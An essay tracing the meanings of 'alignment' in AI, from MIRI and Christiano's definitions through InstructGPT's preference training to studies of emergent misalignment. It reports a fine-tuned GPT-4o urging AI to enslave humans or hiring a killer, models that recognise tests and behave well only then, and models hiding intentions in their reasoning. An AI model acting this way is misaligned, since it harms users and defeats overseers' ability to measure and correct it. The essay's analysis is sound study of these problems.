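How we classify the mistaken assistant depends on why it bought apples. The problem is one of outer alignment if the training objective rewarded apples, and of inner alignment if the objective rewarded the right fruit but the model learned to pursue apples. If the assistant just had too little information about its user, there may be no gap. The confined system has at least one of the gaps, assuming its programmers intended no harm. The accomplice has a gap if its programmers intended it to refuse to help with fraud, but it may have none if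 they intended it to obey every user.

These terms soon caused confusion, and Hubinger offered new definitions in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020). An agent is impact aligned if it takes no actions that we would judge bad or dangerous. It is intent aligned if it would be impact aligned when perfectly pursuing the objective implied by its behaviour. Outer and inner alignment together make a model intent aligned. To be impact aligned as well, the model must be able to pursue its objective competently in unfamiliar situations.

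A reviewer questioned Hubinger's scheme using an example similar to Christiano's assistant that builds a misaligned AI by mistake. In the reviewer's example, a well-meaning AI researcher unwittingly builds a catastrophically dangerous system. The researcher seems to be intent aligned but not impact aligned, so the scheme implies that the researcher lacks competence in unfamiliar situations. The reviewer could not see in what sense this was true, and thought a simple mathematical model would make the definitions clearer.

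Alex Turner objected to dividing alignment into inner and outer problems. According to CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), he criticised the common strategy of capturing what people want in a loss function, training an AI on it, and getting the AI to care only about that objective. He argued that every step involves either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. If he is right, a system could turn out well even if neither the inner nor the outer gap had closed completely.

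### The verdicts compared

None of these works discusses all three cases, so most of the verdicts below follow from the wording of the definitions.

| Source | What counts as aligned | Mistaken assistant | Confined system | Loyal accomplice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein | Reliably pursuing beneficial goals | Aligned if mistakes are rare | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Taylor and colleagues | Behaving in the operators' interests | Aligned if the mistake is minor | Aligned only while confinement holds | Aligned with its operator |
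| Arbital | Producing good outcomes | Depends on the damage | Acceptable if confinement holds | Misaligned |
| Hadfield-Menell | Maximising the human's reward | Aligned | Misaligned | Aligned |
| Everitt and Hutter | Sharing the designer's utility function | Depends on its utility function | Misaligned | Aligned if the fraudster designed it |
| Christiano | Trying to do what the operator wants | Aligned | Misaligned | Aligned |
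| Hubinger and colleagues | No outer or inner gap | Depends on the cause of the mistake | Misaligned | Depends on the programmers' intentions |
| Hubinger, intent | Having an objective that would lead to no bad actions | Aligned | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Hubinger, impact | Taking no bad actions | Depends on the damage | Aligned while confinement holds | Misaligned |

The confined system is misaligned under definitions based on goals, but it can count as aligned under those based on behaviour or outcomes. Whether the accomplice is aligned depends on whose interests a definition uses. Christiano regarded MIRI's 2014 definition as practically equivalent to his own as a research goal, but the accomplice is aligned under his definition and misaligned under MIRI's, because pleasing a fraudster is not a beneficial goal. It is also misaligned under Hubinger's definition, although he and Christiano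 both call their standard "intent alignment".

### Narrow and broad definitions

Rob Bensinger of MIRI traces the confusion to the old name, "Friendly AI", which he thinks MIRI and Russell had understood differently without realising it. To MIRI, friendliness had meant good behaviour by whatever means, so "alignment" also covered confinement and limits on a system's abilities. To Russell, it had meant giving AI good goals that defer to people. Bensinger thinks this disagreement also contributed to the split between Christiano's usage and MIRI's. This part of his account did not quite match Nate Soares's recollections. MIRI's first public definition also gives reason to doubt the account, because it was about a system's goals and would not have covered confinement.

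Bensinger adds that people at MIRI came to use "aligned" to mean something closer to "aimable". Their standard example was to get an AI to make two strawberries identical down to the cells, without causing anything strange or disruptive in the process. The task is useless in itself, but anyone who could get a powerful system to do it safely would know how to aim it at a difficult goal. Bensinger distinguishes this project from intent alignment, and from the more ambitious one of building an AI that works out how to make the future good for everyone. He proposes accepting that "the alignment problem" can refer to any of the three.

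Supporters of the narrow definition argue that it names a problem researchers have some hope of solving. Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, compared defining perfect behaviour and then building a system that produces it with building a system that tries to help and then making it competent. Shah could imagine a person who sincerely tries to help him, but not one who knows the best behaviour for achieving his goals. He thought that a system that tries to help but lacks competence would probably make small mistakes, whereas a slightly wrong definition of perfect behaviour could lead to disaster. He acknowledged that "trying" is an informal concept, while the other approach has an established mathematics of utility functions.

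A critic replied that this division excludes urgent problems from alignment and makes them look less important. A system that sincerely tried to help could still give people power faster than their moral judgement could develop, or persuade them with arguments that were convincing but wrong. Christiano conceded that he should not have defended his definition by saying it left out less urgent problems, because a definition is a bad way to set research priorities. But he still wanted a separate name for the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing, since the other problems probably call for different methods.

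Bensinger argued for the broad definition on the grounds that good outcomes are the reason for doing the research. If researchers worked only on a system's intentions, they might neglect a useful method, such as limiting what the system can do, because it didn't fit the name of their field. He saw one advantage in the narrow definition, because it makes clear that people could use an aligned system to do bad things. But he worried that idealistic newcomers would take it to mean that alignment was only about making AI "Useful To Powerful People".

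Christiano objected that the broad definition excludes almost nothing, since most people who work on AI believe their work will help it produce good outcomes, including those who simply make it more capable. He suggested limiting alignment to problems that AI makes much worse or that better AI design could help solve. This would exclude most of physics but still include much work on ethics and policy.

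Christiano has described a compromise from an earlier discussion with people at MIRI, under which alignment research would include both correcting the aims of an AI that is not trying to do what we want and limiting the harm those aims cause. Keeping a dangerous system on an isolated computer would then count as alignment research, even though the system would still be misaligned.

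## Alignment as something done to language models

The definitions in the last section were mostly for systems that did not exist yet. By 2022 companies were selling language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Engineers had begun to speak of aligning a model as one of the steps in making it, although language researchers already used "alignment" to mean something else.

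### Matching the words of two sentences

In machine translation, aligning two sentences means working out which words in one correspond to which words in the other. For example, when "The black cat does not sleep" is aligned with its French translation, "Le chat noir ne dort pas", "the" matches "le", "black" matches "noir", "cat" matches "chat" and "sleep" matches "dort". The links for "black" and "cat" cross because the French adjective comes after its noun. "Not" matches both "ne" and "pas", and "does" matches no French word.

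In the early 1990s, researchers at IBM showed how a program could learn such links from translated sentences without a dictionary. Given only two pairs, "the cat" with "le chat" and "the dog" with "le chien", the program starts by splitting each French word equally between the two English words in its pair. "The" then has a share in three French words and "cat" in only two, so "chat" makes up a quarter of what goes with "the" and half of what goes with "cat". The program splits "chat" again in that proportion, giving two thirds of it to "cat". After another round, "cat" has 74 per cent of "chat", and "the" has 58 per cent of "le". Further rounds move both shares towards 100 per cent, which is the right answer.

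Researchers score such a program against links that a person has marked by hand. Those links are the standard for the program's output, and neither sentence is a standard for the other. If the person marks six links and the program proposes five, four of them correct, one common formula gives an alignment error rate of 1 − (2 × 4)/(5 + 6), or about 27 per cent.

In September 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio described a neural network that learned to "align and translate" jointly, as their title put it. Before writing each French word, the network gives every English word a weight, and the weights add up to 1. When it is about to write "noir", it might give 0.8 to "black", 0.15 to "cat" and 0.05 to everything else, so it works mainly from "black". This weighting is called attention, and later networks, including those behind today's chatbots, apply it among the words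 of a single text, where there is usually no second sentence to align.

The older sense of alignment, matching words across languages, is still in use. *TransAlign* (2025) uses the part of a translation network that processes the source sentence, and links two words when the network represents them similarly enough. *Evaluating large language models with a word level translation alignment task* tests chatbot-style models on matching words in Ancient Greek and English. A model that its developer has aligned in the newer sense may be good or bad at this task.

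The two senses of "alignment" seem to share only the word. The paper by Bahdanau and his co-authors came out only weeks before MIRI replaced "Friendly AI" with "aligned AI" in its drafts, but no document links the two events. The best evidence on how the newer sense reached language models is the 2022 paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, which suggests that it came from AI safety research. The project came from OpenAI's Alignment team, and one of its members was Paul Christiano, who had defined intent alignment four years earlier. The paper cites work on AI safety and ethics for the meaning of "aligned". It also cites translation research, including a later paper by Bahdanau, but for the idea of using human feedback as a reward.

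### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for software developers who used its language models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) called this the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product.

The earlier model, GPT-3, had learned to predict the next word on web pages. If a user asked it for a short thank-you note, it might produce a list of similar writing exercises, because such a request on a web page often comes from a worksheet. GPT-3 would have done what its training rewarded without writing the note. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) therefore called the training objective itself "misaligned".

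OpenAI's remedy had three steps. In the first, it hired about 40 contractors, whom it called labelers, to write good answers to a range of prompts. The labelers wrote some of the prompts themselves, and others came from customers trying an earlier version of the model. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

Next, the labelers ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. A ranking of four outputs gives six pairs to learn from, and a ranking of nine gives 36. With rankings for about 33,000 prompts, OpenAI trained a reward model, a second network that gives each output a number, *r*. The difference between two numbers stands for the chance that a labeler would prefer one output to the other:

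chance of preferring A to B = 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If a polite note scores 1.5 and a list of exercises scores 0.5, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers the note is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns the highest possible probability to the labelers' actual choices.

The last step was reinforcement learning. The language model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training program adjusted the language model to score higher. Nobody ranked these answers by hand. But the reward model only imitates the labelers, so a language model that trains against it for long enough may find outputs that score well and that people would dislike. To limit this, OpenAI subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model trained on demonstrations:

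score = *r* − *β* ln(*p*/*p*₀).

Here *p* is the probability that the new model gives this output, *p*₀ is the probability that the model from the first step would have given it, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. Suppose *β* is 0.1 and the reward is 2.0 for a gushing note and 1.8 for a plain one. If the new model is 50 times as likely as the first-step model to write the gushing note and twice as likely to write the plain one, the plain note scores higher, at 1.73 against 1.61.

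The process took less than 2 per cent of the computing and data used in GPT-3's original training. It made the model worse at some tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French into English, the kind of task for which IBM's researchers had developed word alignment. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last step.

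In the result that attracted most attention, labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of instructions being followed. The last comparison is the fairest of the three, since an experienced user of GPT-3 would have written such a prompt.

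The small model had learned what kind of answer people wanted, but it had not learned more about the world than the large one. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, although the larger InstructGPT models did better than GPT-3 models of their size.

### Aligned with whom?

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that GPT-3 was "not aligned with" its users and wanted a model that acts as its user intends. For practical purposes, they also adopted a definition from Amanda Askell and others, in which a model is aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, though they could not measure any of these qualities directly.

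The main measure of helpfulness was how often labelers preferred a model's output. The labelers had not written the customers' prompts, so they had to guess what the customers wanted. If a customer typed "Tell me about Mercury" and meant the metal, a labeler might prefer a good answer about the planet.

Honesty depends on whether a speaker believes what they say, and the researchers could not tell what a model believes, so they measured truthfulness instead. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time and GPT-3 41 per cent.

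To assess harm, the labelers at first judged whether an output was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how people would use it. OpenAI switched to narrower questions, such as whether an output was sexual, violent, or unsuitable for a customer assistant. InstructGPT produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

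These aims can conflict. A user who asks for help with a fraud will find a harmless answer unhelpful. Labelers prioritized helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. OpenAI acknowledged that a model trained to follow instructions may be easier to misuse, like the loyal accomplice in the previous section.

The labelers' preferences were not a precise standard either. Two labelers who had helped to train the model agreed about which output was better 73 per cent of the time, so on more than a quarter of the comparisons there was no agreed preference for the model to match. A reward model predicted the choices of the labelers it had learned from with 72 per cent accuracy, and those of other labelers with 70 per cent. It therefore predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have, which is reassuring about the method.

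Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the labelers and the researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". They used those preferences as the reference but set no tolerance for departures from them. A preference rate can show that judges prefer one model to another, but not that either is good enough. OpenAI described the new models as "far from fully aligned".

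### A stage of training and a score

After InstructGPT, an "aligned model" often meant one that had been through this kind of training. Such a model can still give dangerous advice, just as a car's wheels can still be out of line after a wheel alignment. Researchers could therefore describe an aligned model as misaligned without contradicting themselves.

The word also became the name of a quantity. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) describes InstructGPT's reward model as predicting an "alignment score" based on human preference. A translation researcher might expect such a score to count correctly matched words. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the document released with the model in May 2025, included an "alignment assessment" that looked for hidden goals, deception and attempts to conceal dangerous abilities. Few of these would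 affect whether people liked the model's response to an everyday request. By then alignment was also a category for submitting papers. The AAAI call that Mark Liberman received was for a special track on alignment at the association's 2026 conference.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* did more than any other study to make "misalignment" something measured as a rate. It appeared as a preprint in February 2025 and in *Nature* the following January. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) took GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that had already had alignment training, and trained it further on 6,000 programming tasks. Each answer in the training data contained a security flaw and did not warn the user about it. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new tasks.

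The fine-tuned GPT-4o also changed in ways unrelated to code. It might say that AI should enslave humans when asked for its philosophical thoughts about AI, or suggest hiring a killer to a user who had had enough of her husband. Across eight such questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50 per cent for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

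Betley and colleagues ran control experiments to narrow down the cause. They trained one model on secure code and another on the same insecure code, but with a user who had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. They trained a third to comply with harmful requests. None became broadly misaligned in the same way. Since the requested code was just as insecure, they suspect the misalignment came from the intention implied by the training examples. A programmer who secretly adds flaws to a customer's software is behaving badly, and the model may have learned to produce text like a bad person's.

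Training on data other than code can have the same effect. Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on lists of numbers from a model told to be "evil and misaligned", leaving that instruction out of the training data. The lists often included numbers such as 666. The resulting model also gave misaligned answers, most often when the question looked like the training examples. Other researchers have trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips for extreme sports, and these models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time.

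The 20 per cent rate depends on how the researchers counted misaligned answers. According to the supplement to the *Nature* paper, they had GPT-4o itself rate each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it was "aligned with human values". They discarded incoherent answers and counted a score below 30 as misaligned. This is a loose tolerance, since an answer that scores 35 isn't counted. The prompt for the rating also doesn't specify which human values to apply. This hardly matters for advice to hire a killer, which almost any set of values would condemn, but it would matter more for a question about gender roles, another of the eight topics, on which people disagree. Betley and colleagues caution that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

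Betley and colleagues spend about two pages of the supplement defending the word "emergent", which they chose because the effect is stronger in larger models. They call "misalignment" straightforward, because the outputs are clearly not aligned with human values. This standard differs from most of those in the previous section. They describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, so a definition based on what a system is trying to do would be hard to apply. The model also did exactly what its trainers wanted on the programming tasks.

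The choice of words can also suggest an explanation. The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, says that narrow training "erodes" a model's safety alignment, which implies that the model had some alignment to lose. Erosion may be part of the explanation for a model such as GPT-4o. But Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, which had learned to predict text but had never had any alignment training, so erosion can't explain the effect there. They found that the base model gave misaligned answers more often than the version with alignment training, but they warn against relying on the exact rates, because the base model answered everything in code and it was difficult to tell a harmful answer from an insecure program.

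### Is one word enough?

Some scholars think that the word now covers too much. Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025), in *Desired behaviors*, distinguish four senses of alignment in work on language models:

- a technical sense in the modelling of sequences
- a sense that concerns the ethical evaluation of what a pre-trained model produces
- the use of fine-tuning to bring in outside values and suppress undesired behaviour
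- a sense with extreme stakes, in philosophical discussions of threats to human existence

The list breaks the subject into parts, which are not in chronological order. People discussing existential risk named the alignment problem in 2014, years before OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3.

Schwerzmann and Campolo argue that alignment bridges statistical norms, the patterns a model finds in its training text, and moral norms, the ways people think it ought to behave. If most of the nurses in the training text are women, a model that calls every nurse "she" follows a statistical norm but may break a moral one. They object that alignment turns ethics into a problem of control, which weakens people's ability to make substantive ethical judgements and political decisions about AI. For example, a hospital working out how to align a chatbot so that it breaks bad news gently may never consider whether a chatbot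 should be doing this.

That is a fair warning about how institutions behave, but splitting the word into four would not make the hospital ask the question. A broad word may even help. If "aligned" meant only that a model had been fine-tuned, the hospital's engineers could report that the chatbot was aligned and stop there. Because the word also refers to what people value, a nurse can reply that the patients don't want the chatbot.

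Jha and colleagues make the stronger claim that some of the things people call alignment compete with one another. They distinguish three ideals. Task Reliability, where they place InstructGPT, means that a system does what its developers want. Social Judiciousness means that a system, in the setting where people use it, does not create or worsen harmful trends in society. Takeover Avoidance means that a very capable future system does not work towards outcomes that people would find disastrous. Their main example of a conflict is an attempt to stop language models from making things up.

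| Ideal | What has to be aligned | With what | Effect of fewer false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure | Developers' intentions | Better |
| Social Judiciousness | Systems in real use | An outside moral standard | Better, because less misinformation spreads |
| Takeover Avoidance | What a very capable system works towards | Outcomes without a takeover | Possibly worse |

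The last entry is the surprising one, because a model that makes fewer mistakes about the world may also make fewer mistakes about its own situation, such as whether somebody is testing it. If its goals were bad, this would help it behave well during the test and pursue them afterwards. A researcher worried about takeover might therefore want new safeguards before making the improvement. Jha had raised this conflict briefly in an informal 2024 piece with Grietzer.

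Other conflicts are less speculative. A recommendation system that maximises clicks may satisfy its developers but make its users addicted. Training a model to keep objectionable content out of its written reasoning looks like progress on Task Reliability, but it may teach the model to hide its intentions and leave the bad behaviour in place.

Jha and colleagues consider the objection that all these ideals belong to a single concept. They reply that no single ideal can unify them if a change that serves one can damage another, and compare the ideals to being red all over and green all over. The comparison is too strong. A drug can lower a patient's blood pressure and damage the kidneys, but a doctor can treat both as matters of health and weigh one against the other. A developer could regard accuracy, social effects and the risk of takeover as parts of alignment in the same way. The hallucination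 example is also unproven, since Jha and colleagues leave to future research the question of how much such improvements add to a model's ability to scheme.

Jha and colleagues are more convincing about the practical problems with the broad word. The European Union's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent, but does not distinguish the three ideals when it discusses how to audit models. A regulator who asked only for an "alignment audit" could get a test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer or a test of whether it treats ethnic groups differently, and the first reveals nothing about the second. Jha and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis by Roytburg and Miller, who found that people working on AI ethics and people working on AI safety mostly cite their own side. Jha and colleagues recommend that conferences recruit separate reviewers for different kinds of alignment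 and that papers use qualified terms such as "preference alignment". The field can do this and still keep the name "alignment", just as doctors keep the word "health" but order particular blood tests. *Disentangling AI Alignment* (Baum, 2025) also offers a structured taxonomy and keeps the name.

The most hostile criticism concerns motives, or at least incentives. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that many AI terms have a familiar meaning that impresses the public and a narrow technical one that experts can retreat to. They call this "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight". To the public and policymakers, "alignment" suggests moral harmony between machines and people, but it usually means that a developer has trained a model on preferences or got it to satisfy certain constraints. A company can thus appear to promise ethical behaviour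 when it has committed only to a technique. LaCroix and colleagues do not claim that this has to be deliberate. A researcher may sincerely mean the narrow sense and still benefit when an investor hears the broad one.

The InstructGPT paper's abstract describes models that are "not aligned with their users" and a promising way of aligning them with "human intent". Later, the paper explains that the judges were about 40 contractors and that the result does not extend to human values in general. LaCroix and colleagues could say that this fits the pattern they criticize, with a large claim at the front and a smaller one to fall back on. But any scientist who uses an ordinary word and then defines it carefully will produce the same pattern, so it cannot distinguish a misleading paper from a scrupulous one. A better test is whether the conclusions go beyond what was measured. OpenAI's announcement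 passes on the most important point here, because it states that nothing guarantees alignment with the preferences of any broader group. A company would fail this test if it cited a high preference rate as proof that its model was ethical.

LaCroix and colleagues also observe that developers of older, rule-based AI would have called unintended behaviour a bug. That is still the better word for some failures, and it makes clear whose job it is to fix them. It fits GPT-3 less well, since no faulty code produced the unwanted list of writing exercises. The developers deliberately chose next-word prediction because there is an enormous amount of text to learn from, and the program carried it out correctly.

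Surprisingly, LaCroix himself uses "alignment" in the broad sense. In a governance paper he presented at the same conference in June 2026, he divides misalignment into three sources: the objective may be wrong, people may be unable to see what the system is doing, and the people it affects may want different things. One of his examples is software that predicts crime from past arrests. Arrest records are a poor measure of crime, the developers and the police know more about the system than residents do, and the communities most affected have the least power to correct it. If only the first of these faults were called an alignment problem, it would be easier for a developer to fix the data and consider the work finished.

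## Whether the AI term comes from engineering, and how far the likeness holds

Engineers had aligned spindles, shafts and synchros for generations before AI researchers started using the word, but this does not show that the researchers borrowed it from them or that the two kinds of alignment work in the same way. Evidence of borrowing would have to come from what particular people read and said in about 2014, while the likeness depends on how lathes, servos and AI systems behave.

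### Did AI researchers take the word from engineers?

Anyone who claims that AI researchers took the word from engineering has to show that engineers already used it, that the researchers knew this, and that they drew on it when they chose a name. Engineers certainly used it, since Burley wrote of an "alignment error" in 1915, 99 years before MIRI changed its drafts. The researchers must have known this, at least in the way that most car owners have heard of wheel alignment. Stuart Russell also knew some control theory, since his work on inverse reinforcement learning uses its mathematics. But that mathematics uses terms like "cost" and "optimal", and there is no evidence that he had read about aligning a synchro.

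No known document shows that the researchers drew on the engineers' use. Russell used "aligned" in his 2014 essay without citing anyone. Rob Bensinger has given two accounts of how MIRI got the word, and he doesn't mention engineering in either. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein defined "aligned" by the goals a system pursues. Paul Christiano remembers an explanation that came from economics. Eliezer Yudkowsky came closest to naming an engineering source when he wrote on Arbital that alignment was like pointing a rocket. The comparison explains what he wanted the word to suggest, not where he found it, and he seems to have added it after the page first appeared in March 2015, by which time MIRI had been using the name for months.

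The phrases in which the word first appeared also count against an engineering source. MIRI's drafts had "aligned with the intentions of its programmers", its 2014 agenda had "aligned with human interests", and Russell wrote of "the values of the human race". Engineers align a shaft with another shaft or a receiver with a frequency, whereas aligning things with somebody's interests is the language of economists and managers, who had been writing about incentive alignment since at least 1985. If AI researchers had taken the word from machining or control engineering, they would probably have taken some related terms too, such as "tolerance" or "error signal". Russell did later allow for a margin of error in "probably approximately aligned" learning, but he adapted that phrase from machine learning theory.

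Some writers trace the term to economics. In The New York Times' *If 'All Models Are Wrong'* (2021), his introduction to an interview with Brian Christian, Ezra Klein wrote that "alignment problem" began there as a description of systems and incentives that fail to align with our goals. He did not name an economist who had used the phrase. The wording of 2014 fits an origin in economics better than one in engineering, but by then people in many fields spoke of aligning interests, and a researcher could have picked up the expression without reading any economics. Tallam (2025), in *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI*, says that the concept emerged in philosophy, psychology, political science and engineering, but does not trace the word to a text in any of them.

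The most likely explanation is the one Mark Liberman suggested on Language Log, that the word was already part of ordinary intellectual language. The evidence for this is thin, and a single email from autumn 2014 in which Russell or Yudkowsky compared an AI system to a servo could change that judgement.

### The rocket alignment problem

Yudkowsky developed the rocket comparison at length in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue that MIRI published in 2018. It is set in a world where people have built aircraft by trial and error but have not discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute (also MIRI), tells a sceptic, Alfonso, that nobody knows how to make a rocket arrive at the Moon. She doesn't think it matters whether Google or North Korea launches the rocket, because neither could hit the target.

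Alfonso suggests pointing the rocket at the Moon and letting the pilot steer. Beth replies that a rocket whose nose is clearly lined up with the Moon will not go there. She would be right in our own world, because the Moon moves at about one kilometre a second and so travels roughly 265,000 kilometres, or 76 times its own width, during a three-day flight. Alfonso then proposes aiming where the Moon will be, but that fails too, because gravity bends the rocket's path.

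A machinist would call Alfonso's rocket aligned because its axis points straight at its reference, the Moon, but the rocket still misses. Beth uses "alignment" to mean knowing which course leads to the target. The rocket is not much like a servo either. A pilot who steers is part of a feedback loop, but the pilot needs to know what counts as an error. If the right course curves away from the Moon for much of the journey, a pilot who keeps turning the nose back towards the Moon takes the rocket further off course.

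Beth's colleagues therefore study the simpler question of how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. They call this the "tiling positions" problem. The name alludes to MIRI's work on "tiling agents", which is about how an AI system could make sure that the systems it builds will behave as it does. They also work on "logical undiscreteness", which we would call calculus. It stands for logical uncertainty, the problem of reasoning about mathematical facts that one has not had time to work out. Beth wants to raise the chance of a successful Moon landing from about zero, but she does not expect theorems to make success certain.

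The dialogue argues for doing basic research before anyone can apply it, and makes no claim about the history of the word "alignment". But Yudkowsky had the idea well before 2018. MIRI's 2015 blog post *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* began as an attempt to turn an early draft of the dialogue into an essay. Yudkowsky may therefore have had rockets in mind soon after MIRI took up the name, or even at the time. If Bensinger is right that Russell proposed the word, the rocket comparison would at most explain why Yudkowsky liked it.

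The 2015 post also leaves the choice of destination out of alignment. In its rocket analogy, safety engineers keep the rocket from exploding, people working on "target selection" decide where on the Moon to land, and alignment researchers work out how to get there. As a first benchmark, the post proposes programming an extremely powerful computer, with a factory and plenty of money, to make as much diamond as possible. MIRI thought that doing this reliably would complete a large share of alignment research. But a machine that turned everything it could reach into diamond would not count as aligned under MIRI's 2014 definition, which required beneficial goals.

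People still disagree about whether alignment includes choosing the goal. The forum post *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* distinguishes getting an AI to pursue a given goal ("Aimability") from choosing that goal ("Goalcraft"), and criticizes the merging of the two. In informal Twitter polls by the post's author, answers split about evenly between the two meanings. Such polls mostly reach the author's own followers, but they suggest that even people who follow the subject disagree about what the word covers.

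Readers of the dialogue found other gaps in the comparison. One thought that a closer parallel would have engineers who were unsure what the Moon was. Another pointed out that a rocket's parts keep the same functions throughout the flight, so engineers can model it. A self-improving AI system would be more like a rocket that used its exhaust to melt down and remake its own parts on the way. Beth calls the work urgent because it will probably take the longest, but she doesn't argue that the first attempt has to succeed. Rocket engineers who miss the Moon can usually try again, but many people who worry about very powerful AI doubt that there would be a second attempt.

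### A lathe, a servo and a chatbot

The likeness is easier to judge with real machines than with an imaginary rocket. The table applies the five opening questions to a lathe, the radar aerial whose detector has a false zero, and a chatbot trained on the preferences of paid raters, as InstructGPT was.

| Question | Lathe | Servo with a false zero | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do people align? | The spindle axis | The aerial's angle | The chatbot's answers |
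| With what reference? | The path of the carriage | The ordered angle | What users want, as raters judge it |
| How do they measure the departure? | With a test bar and dial indicator | By the detector's voltage, which is zero when the aerial is 1 degree off | By how often raters prefer the answers, or by a reward model's score |
| What tolerance applies? | A published limit, in millimetres over the length of the bar | The accuracy the user needs, in degrees | No agreed figure |
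| Which side do they adjust? | The headstock | The aerial, and the detector if someone finds the fault | The model, and sometimes the raters' instructions |

The servo is the more useful comparison for a chatbot, because in both cases a measurement drives the correction, and the measurement can be wrong. Suppose a chatbot can sound more or less confident, on a scale from 0 to 10. Users are best served at 4, which is as much confidence as the chatbot's knowledge justifies, so the value of an answer to them is −(*c* − 4)², where *c* is the confidence. Raters notice this value, but they also like confidence for its own sake and add 2*c* to their score:

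score = −(*c* − 4)² + 2*c*.

The score is 8 at a confidence of 4, 9 at 5, and 8 at 6, so training settles at 5. A developer who watched only the score would think training was complete. By the formula OpenAI used to relate scores to preferences, raters would choose the answer at 5 over the better one at 4 about 73 per cent of the time. More training would only hold the chatbot more firmly at 5, just as more amplification held the aerial at the wrong angle.

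Part of the lathe inspector's method also carries over. Raters may favour whichever answer they see first. A researcher can cancel this bias by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results, just as the inspector turns the spindle half a turn to cancel the seating error of the test bar. Averaging does not remove the raters' preference for confident answers, because that preference is the same in both orders. To detect it, the researcher needs a check that doesn't depend on the raters' taste, such as comparing how sure the chatbot sounds with how often it is right. The telescope and landmark provided the same kind of independent check on the aerial's direction.

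### Where the likeness fails

Many questions put to a chatbot have no landmark to check the answer against. Suppose a user asks for help with a letter breaking off contact with a brother. One rater wants the chatbot to write a good letter, and another wants it to suggest waiting a week first. Both may understand the request perfectly, and a better instrument won't show which of them is right.

Engineers choose their references too, as a car maker chooses the toe of the front wheels. The buyer and maker of a lathe both want it to turn straight bars, and they can agree on a table of limits before delivery. But with an AI system, people also disagree about who should choose the reference. LaCroix asks for whom a system is aligned, and the user, the company and the brother could each give a different answer.

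Researchers also have no agreed unit for measuring alignment. They report the share of comparisons a model wins, its average score out of 100, or the percentage of its answers that count as misaligned, and nobody can convert one of these into another. Everitt and Hutter defined misalignment as a single quantity, but calculating it requires the designer's full utility function, which nobody knows how to write down.

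Even with a unit, it might be hard to set a tolerance. On a lathe, doubling the tilt of the spindle doubles the taper, so a limit on the tilt also limits the taper. In an AI system's objective, a small error may have a large effect. The irrigation software's objective left out only the river, and the software ran the river dry. Before setting a tolerance for errors in an objective, an engineer would have to show that errors within that tolerance have small effects.

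The last difference is that an AI system may respond to the test itself. An indicator's plunger can slightly disturb a lathe by pressing on the bar, but it presses the same way each time, so the inspector can allow for it. A language model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of ordinary conversations, recognises nine tests out of ten, and never misbehaves when it recognises one. Testers will measure a rate of 1 per cent, and running more tests will make that figure more precise without correcting it.

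Ordinary machines can also be built to behave differently when tested. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut emissions during them. Engineers at the company had written that software on purpose, so investigators could look for the people and the code responsible. But a model might learn to behave this way in training without anyone intending it.

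### Proposals from control theory and systems engineering

Some researchers think that alignment research should make more use of control engineers' methods, whatever the history of the word. *Out of Control* (2025) argues that alignment needs formal control theory and an "alignment control stack". It cites textbooks on optimal, robust and adaptive control alongside AI safety papers on subjects such as corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it).

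*When control meets large language models* (2026), a review, describes how engineers use language models to help design controllers and how researchers use control theory to analyse language models. The researchers treat a model as a state-space system, which has an internal state that changes step by step as inputs arrive. They can then ask whether suitable inputs could bring the model to a desired state (controllability), whether its internal state can be inferred from its outputs (observability), and whether it settles after a disturbance (stability). Some also connect the model to an external controller that monitors its outputs and sends back corrections.

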